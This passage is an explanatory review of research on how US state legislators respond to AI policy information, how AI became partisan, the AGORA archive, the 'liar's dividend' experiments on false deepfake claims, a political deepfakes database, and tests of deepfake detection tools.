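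Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The researchers couldn't randomise either trait, so these are correlations. They still create a practical problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators, because the legislatures that most need outside information may be the least able to engage with it.

The 30% is a relative increase, so if 100 out of 1,000 legislators had responded to the control email, 130 out of 1,000 would have responded to a story. The control email also contained almost nothing about AI, so the comparison shows that some content about AI attracts more interest than none. The finding that stories and expert information attracted similar interest is more informative.

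Schiff and Schiff describe stories as "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured attention. A legislator may click on a story about a wrongful arrest and still vote against limits on facial recognition, and in many offices an aide may do the clicking. Attention is a reasonable measure in a study of agenda-setting because an issue needs it before anyone drafts a bill. But the experiment can't show whether stories and facts would be equally effective at later stages. Facts might matter more once a legislator has to defend the details of a bill.

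Zelizer (2018) went further in *Legislating while Learning*, using field experiments to test how staff briefings and other sources of information affect legislators' policy positions. A similar design for AI would follow the legislators who received each email and compare the bills they sponsored and the votes they cast. The effects would probably be small and hard to detect, since one email has little influence on a vote.

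Based on the experiment, Schiff and Schiff advise advocates to use stories as well as facts, try different approaches with different groups, and not assume that only economic arguments work.

### How AI became a partisan issue

Legislators of both parties responded to the same emails in 2021, which fits how bipartisan early AI policy was. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff ask what explains this bipartisanship and what might end it. They combined a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, run around the end of 2021, with the histories of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

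In the survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. The parties differed more on remedies, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation. They also differed more on particular uses, such as policing, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

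Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats, so percentages for that group have a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap between the parties on policing is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a result such as 76% versus 70% is weak evidence that the parties agreed.

The laws give a clearer picture of how division begins.

| Law | Main requirement | Focus of debate | Outcome |
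|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information on tools that assess defendants before trial | Bias, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Privacy and transparency | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on the race and ethnicity of applicants when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed |
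| Colorado, 2021 | Tests and reports by insurers on their own use of AI | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools | Several risks, including discrimination | Republicans split |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan division: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue falls into. The Idaho bill shows how a sponsor can avoid them. It originally required proof that risk-assessment tools were free of bias, but opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to fix. Its Republican sponsor then argued instead that people should at least be able to see how the tools worked. The legislature removed the bias requirement and passed the rest unanimously.

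The trade association for bail insurers also helped to draft the Idaho bill and testified for it. Risk-assessment tools threaten these companies because they can help courts release defendants without bail. An industry that AI threatens may therefore push Republicans towards regulation. In Colorado, by contrast, ten insurance associations opposed rules on AI that their own members used.

The authors call one strategy "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is an established field, such as criminal justice or education, with its own interest groups, arguments and favoured solutions. Because AI affects many fields, its advocates have some choice about where to place it and can look for the field with the friendliest politics. This differs from the older idea of venue shopping, which means choosing a favourable institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. In Idaho, supporters presented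 the bill as one about government use of technology in general. A civil liberties group won over some sceptical legislators by telling them about the state's earlier trouble with an algorithm for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

The Colorado facial recognition law is a less certain example. It covered schools as well as police, and the authors argue that this helped to take it out of the usual partisan fight over crime. But all six academics who gave evidence supported the bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and the companies that sold the technology had little lobbying experience. Any of these could explain why some Republicans voted for it. The four case studies, all of enacted laws, show plausible ways that division starts or stays dormant, but not how often each trigger matters or whether partisan conflict killed other bills.

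Even in the early period, the parties could agree on individual bills while states differed along partisan lines in whether they acted at all. Separate research on 2018 to 2022, which a guest describes in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, found that states under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI policy, and that states were less likely to do so when inflation or unemployment rose.

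Jacobson and colleagues believe that the opportunity for bipartisan action has narrowed since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and legislators have moved from notice and consent to stricter rules. Changes in federal politics broadly fit this view. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed new regulators and licences for AI. By mid-2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the mood was less fearful, and what Congress should do about state AI laws had become a major point of dispute.

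This only partly supports the theory, because a new administration had taken office in between, and a dispute over state laws is about federal and state power as well as party. The survey and case studies also end in 2022, so they provide much better evidence of the early agreement than of its decline. Repeating the survey with the same questions would show whether legislators' views have diverged or whether the bills they consider have become more divisive.

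### AGORA, an archive of AI laws

Studying a handful of laws closely takes so long that researchers can easily miss the wider pattern. AGORA, the archive that GRAIL runs with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is meant to help them see it. It includes laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents from the United States and elsewhere. Users can browse collections such as Chinese law and policy, company pledges, and the AI provisions of the 2025 US defence authorisation act.

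In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) say they compile, screen and annotate the archive's entries through a mix of manual and automated work. The text of each document comes from official sources, and according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, analysts and annotators write the summaries and add the tags. The tags cover risks, potential harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the areas in which people use AI.

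The archive has grown from just over 330 documents at its launch in 2024 to more than 1,000, according to CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*. Teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University have joined GRAIL in finding and annotating new documents. In April 2026 the MIT team published *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which sorts more than 1,000 AGORA documents by further categories such as industry sector, legislative status and stage of an AI system's life.

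GRAIL's own results on US legislation are harder to find. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2025 conference talk on how US legislators approach autonomous weapons and national security, but it doesn't include the findings or indicate whether the research used AGORA.

AGORA could help to answer Schiff's question about whether the ethical concerns in the federal documents lead to specific action. Its tags cover both harms and incentives for compliance, so a researcher could count how many laws that mention bias also penalise it, and compare Democratic states with Republican ones. The count would depend on which documents the team had chosen to include, and the tags wouldn't show whether anyone enforced the penalties.

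## What do deepfakes, and false claims of deepfakes, do to politics?

People usually worry that voters will believe political deepfakes, but voters who know how easy it is to fake a video may also doubt a genuine one. A politician caught on camera could exploit that doubt. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend", the benefit someone gains by falsely calling a true, damaging story fake.

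Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that real scandals are fake, and how such claims might work. One strategy is informational uncertainty, where the politician suggests that nobody can tell what is true any more. When images of police violence in Catalonia spread in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and urged patience. The other is oppositional rallying, where the politician blames enemies to rally supporters. When tapes emerged of the American mayor Jim Fouts making derogatory comments about women and Black people, he called the tapes "phony" and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

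### Five experiments on false denials

The researchers ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and disclosed where they later departed from the plans. Each respondent learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Of the respondents, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched it on video.

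The researchers then randomly assigned the politician's response. In four studies, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, using one of the two routes. The other study compared an informational uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Respondents rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score. At the end, the researchers told respondents that the politicians had never made these false claims.

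| False claim | Compared with | Scandal shown as | Effect on support (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | Silence | Text | 0.17 |
| Oppositional rallying | Silence | Text | 0.21 |
| Informational uncertainty | Apology | Text | 0.10 |
| Informational uncertainty | Plain denial | Text | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Informational uncertainty | Silence | Video | Not significant in 2021 or 2022 |
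| Oppositional rallying | Silence | Video | Not significant in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

In the first study, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim that the story was misinformation.

The comparison with a plain denial matters most for Chesney and Citron's idea, because politicians could deny things long before deepfakes existed. The extra gain of 0.06 over a plain denial could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.15, so the true gain could be zero or nearly as large as the whole advantage over silence. The experiments show that a false claim of misinformation works better than silence or an apology, but it remains unclear whether it works better than an ordinary false denial. Schiff and his co-authors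 suggest that plain denials may work better than they used to because people now expect misinformation, but their study couldn't test this.

### Results that went against expectations

Oppositional rallying and informational uncertainty both worked on nearly everyone, though the researchers had expected rallying to work best on the politician's own party and uncertainty to work best on independents. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations within the politician's party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. Those opponents typically moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" on questions about support, so the change might not win the politician many votes.

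The researchers also expected false claims to work by making people doubt the scandal. In three of the studies, support for the politician generally rose, but belief in the scandal didn't change significantly. In the last study, they asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the offensive words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. They prefer the newer question but urge caution, since their conclusion depends on which measure they use. Some respondents may have believed the story and still liked a politician who stood up to the press.

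The false claims also did not reduce general trust in the media compared with no reply. Trust was already low, at 23–33% among people who saw no reply, and a single claim may be too little to lower it further. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but this could be because an apology confirms that the reporting was right.

The researchers had predicted a smaller dividend for video than for text, but in three out of four tests they found no significant dividend for video at all. The exception was oppositional rallying in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Between the first study and this one, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, but the survey company also changed, so the researchers couldn't tell which change mattered. Part of the gap between text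 and video may come from the wording, since calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one.

### Would the dividend be as large outside a survey?

One of the studies also tested fact-checking as a remedy. Among respondents who saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim, the gain in support disappeared. In *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a policy brief on the experiments, Williamson concludes that fact-checking "effectively eliminates" the dividend. This is too strong, because the gain in that study was only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline significance, which left little for the fact-check to remove. The fact-check also came immediately after the false claim, which seldom happens in a real campaign.

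Respondents saw the scandal and the reply within minutes of each other, which may also have exaggerated the dividend itself. Outside an experiment, politicians can repeat a denial for weeks while journalists keep producing evidence against it. The scandals were all about offensive remarks, and for ethical reasons the researchers chose politicians who had left office. Loyal supporters of a current leader might accept a denial more readily, or their opinions might be so fixed that a denial makes no difference.

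The video results are the most likely to be out of date, since the researchers collected them before convincing video generators became widely available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way to think about this change by treating the liar's dividend as the probability a reasonable viewer would assign to a genuine recording being fake. If viewers have no other clue, the dividend is 0.10 when 90% of damaging recordings are genuine, and rises to 0.40 when that share falls to 60%.

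Digital signatures that forgers can't copy would remove the dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. Suppose again that 90% of recordings are genuine, and that cameras sign 80% of the genuine ones. Out of 100 recordings, 18 are genuine but unsigned and 10 are fake, so the dividend on an unsigned recording is 10/28, or about 0.36. A witness whose old phone can't sign recordings would be easier to dismiss. The model covers only what viewers believe, but Schiff's experiments suggest that a politician may gain support even when belief in the scandal hardly changes.

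Newer research has started to look at video and at real cases. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) designed an online experiment in which a politician responds to a video with either a false deepfake claim or an apology, a comparison that Schiff and his co-authors had made only for text. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan, where the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in July 2023 that an authentic recording was AI-generated. People trusted his tweet less than one that spread an actual deepfake, but they were more uncertain about his. One case can't show how often such denials fail, and a politician may only need to create uncertainty. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about war-crimes trials, where challenging a genuine video can have procedural value without persuading the judges.

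### When the video really is fake

If voters are reluctant to disbelieve video, an innocent politician may struggle to rebut a real deepfake. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Deepfakes and "cheapfakes", which are made by simpler editing, were equally damaging. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm.

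Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found deepfakes about as believable as false text or audio. The two results are compatible if a video can hurt a politician without being unusually believable. Michael Hameleers and colleagues found something like this in research described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Deepfakes damaged politicians even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. If so, proving a video false would only partly repair the harm.

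### A database of political deepfakes

Researchers made many of the fakes in these experiments themselves. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database for studying the fakes people actually post. GRAIL maintains the database, which contains images and videos, mostly in English and from the United States. It left out audio-only fakes at first to keep the project manageable.

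An incident can be a deepfake, a cheapfake, or an image or video that people have called fake but that may be authentic. It must also be politically salient, meaning that a politician posted it, it shows a political figure, or it concerns a political event such as an election or a disaster response. Analysts check five large social media platforms every week, using separate accounts that lean Democratic and Republican, and add cases from the news and other collections. Two people code each incident, and a third settles any lasting disagreement.

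The database records who made, shared and appeared in each item, how many people saw it, and whether the person who posted it presented it as real. It also records the item's apparent purpose (such as satire or damage to a reputation), the harm it depicts, and who appears as hero or villain. It lists real-world harm separately, such as the brief fall in the US stock market after a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. By October 2025 the database had 939 images and 502 videos.

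Walker and her co-authors hoped the collection would reveal how common political deepfakes are and help provide the missing causal evidence about their effects. It is better suited to describing the deepfakes themselves. The analysts look for prominent cases, so the collection isn't a random sample of what people see, and a record that a fake appeared before an election can't show whether it changed any votes.

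### Most of the 2024 fakes were not trying to fool anyone

Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, used the database to sort deepfakes into four types, based on whether they look realistic and whether they flatter their subject. They applied these types to a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election.

| Type | Realistic? | Portrayal | Example | Share in 2024 |
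|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | A fabricated affair or illegal deal | 11.6% |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | A powerful speech that the politician never gave | 10.1% |
| Foefake | No | Negative | An opponent as Darth Vader | 34.8% |
| Fanfake | No | Positive | A candidate as a superhero | 43.5% |

More than three-quarters of the sample was therefore unrealistic. Some fanfakes of Donald Trump featured P'Nut, a pet squirrel that had become a symbol of government overreach after officials put it down. These images could create a pleasant association even if nobody believed that the squirrel supported Trump. Schiff and his co-authors think such content may work through humour and emotion, and they want more research on its risks.

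Deceptive items were fairly clearly a minority in this sample, but their exact share is uncertain. The percentages correspond to about eight darkfakes, and even with random sampling the true share could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 21%. Glowfakes can mislead people too, and counting them as deceptive would bring the total to nearly 22%. The researchers also report that newer AI tools were no more likely than traditional editing to produce darkfakes, but with so few darkfakes they could have missed a considerable difference.

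Counting posts also gives a fake with a hundred views the same weight as one with a million. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached small audiences, but the few highly realistic ones drew more engagement than most other types of political deepfake. If the same was true in the United States, darkfakes had a larger share of the influence than their 11.6% share of the posts.

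In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) assembled another collection from the 2024 election, with 231 images, videos and audio clips. They took some items from Schiff's database, so the two collections overlap, and others from fact-checkers and news alerts. Republicans were the subject of 51.5% of the items and Democrats of 35.5%, while the rest showed both. They mainly studied timing and engagement, and didn't test whether realistic attacks were rare.

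Its main conclusion is that deepfakes surged before major campaign events. But 149 of the 231 items date from six days in mid-August, which the researchers place before the Democratic convention. Two of those days fell during the convention, which opened on 19 August. The surge also began the day after Elon Musk's company xAI released an image generator with few restrictions on 13 August, and that release could explain the timing just as well as the convention does.

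Wack and his co-authors recommend detection and quick debunking for darkfakes, and education about propaganda for glowfakes. They say foefakes raise questions about the limits of satire, and warn that a blanket campaign against deepfakes could restrict legitimate political expression. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument with interviews from Taiwan and India. The word "deepfakes" had an outsized influence there on which misuses fact-checkers and officials expected and which responses they prioritised.

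### Can software spot them?

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues, including Schiff, tested detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos from the database. They measured how well each tool separated fake from genuine items using AUC, the chance that the tool rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 50%.

| Type of tool | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
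|---|---|---|
| Academic and government detectors | 75% | 74% |
| Commercial detectors | 96% | 78% |
| General AI models (GPT-5 in both cases) | 97% | 85% |

A tool with a good AUC can still give wrong verdicts if its threshold for calling something fake is poorly set. About 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that called every video fake would have been right about 82% of the time. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than that. One of them, Hive Moderation, labeled about two-thirds of the fake videos as real.

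False alarms matter more for the liar's dividend than missed fakes do, because a politician could cite a detector that labels genuine footage as fake. The published rates imply that Reality Defender, the most accurate commercial tool on images, wrongly flagged about 4 of the 32 genuine images. That sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but the errors are a reason not to treat one tool's result as proof.

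The test was in some ways harder than ordinary deepfake detection, because the team counted memes, cartoons and simple edits as fake, while many of the tools look for AI-generated faces. It may have been easier in other ways, because some of the general AI models can search the web and fact-checkers had already written about many of these cases. A model that finds an old fact-check would be less useful in the first hours after a new fake appears. According to the paper's abstract, simple manipulations such as blurring or compression can defeat the detectors, but in the paper's results most tools' scores barely changed.

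The team tested the commercial tools in September 2025, and both detectors and generators have developed since then. Lin and colleagues recommend using detection as one layer of protection, alongside media literacy, platform policies and regulation.

### From the 2024 warnings to the 2026 midterms

In May 2024 Schiff, Kaylyn Schiff and Bueno warned about the coming presidential election in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, published by Brookings. They presented their experimental results and suggested that false claims that a video is a deepfake might become more effective as people learned about the technology. The 2023 paper on the database had gone further, listing possible harms that included lost trust in institutions and democratic backsliding.

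After the election, Schiff and his co-authors put more emphasis on how few of the fakes were meant to deceive. This change of tone doesn't contradict the 2024 warning about false denials. To test that warning, researchers would have to count how often politicians dismissed genuine material as fake and find out whether it helped them. The database includes authentic items that people have called fake, so it could supply some of the cases.

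By late 2025 campaigns and governments were themselves posting all four types. Wack and colleagues describe a realistic deepfake that Andrew Cuomo's team used to attack Zohran Mamdani in the New York mayoral race, and White House images of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman.

Far more money went into AI-generated political content in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads up to 11 October, with $137 million spent on them, or more than $600,000 per ad on average, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Candidates have begun to turn to lawyers, Josephine Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Foreign interference also continued. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes a campaign of fake celebrity videos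 against Democratic candidates, which two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees attributed to Russia.

The 2024 sample is a poor guide to these ads. A supporter who posts a picture of a candidate as a superhero may reach only people who already agree, but a campaign can pay to show a fabricated scene to undecided voters. Sorting the 220 ads into the four types and weighting each ad by its spending or audience would show whether realistic attacks are still a small part of what voters see.
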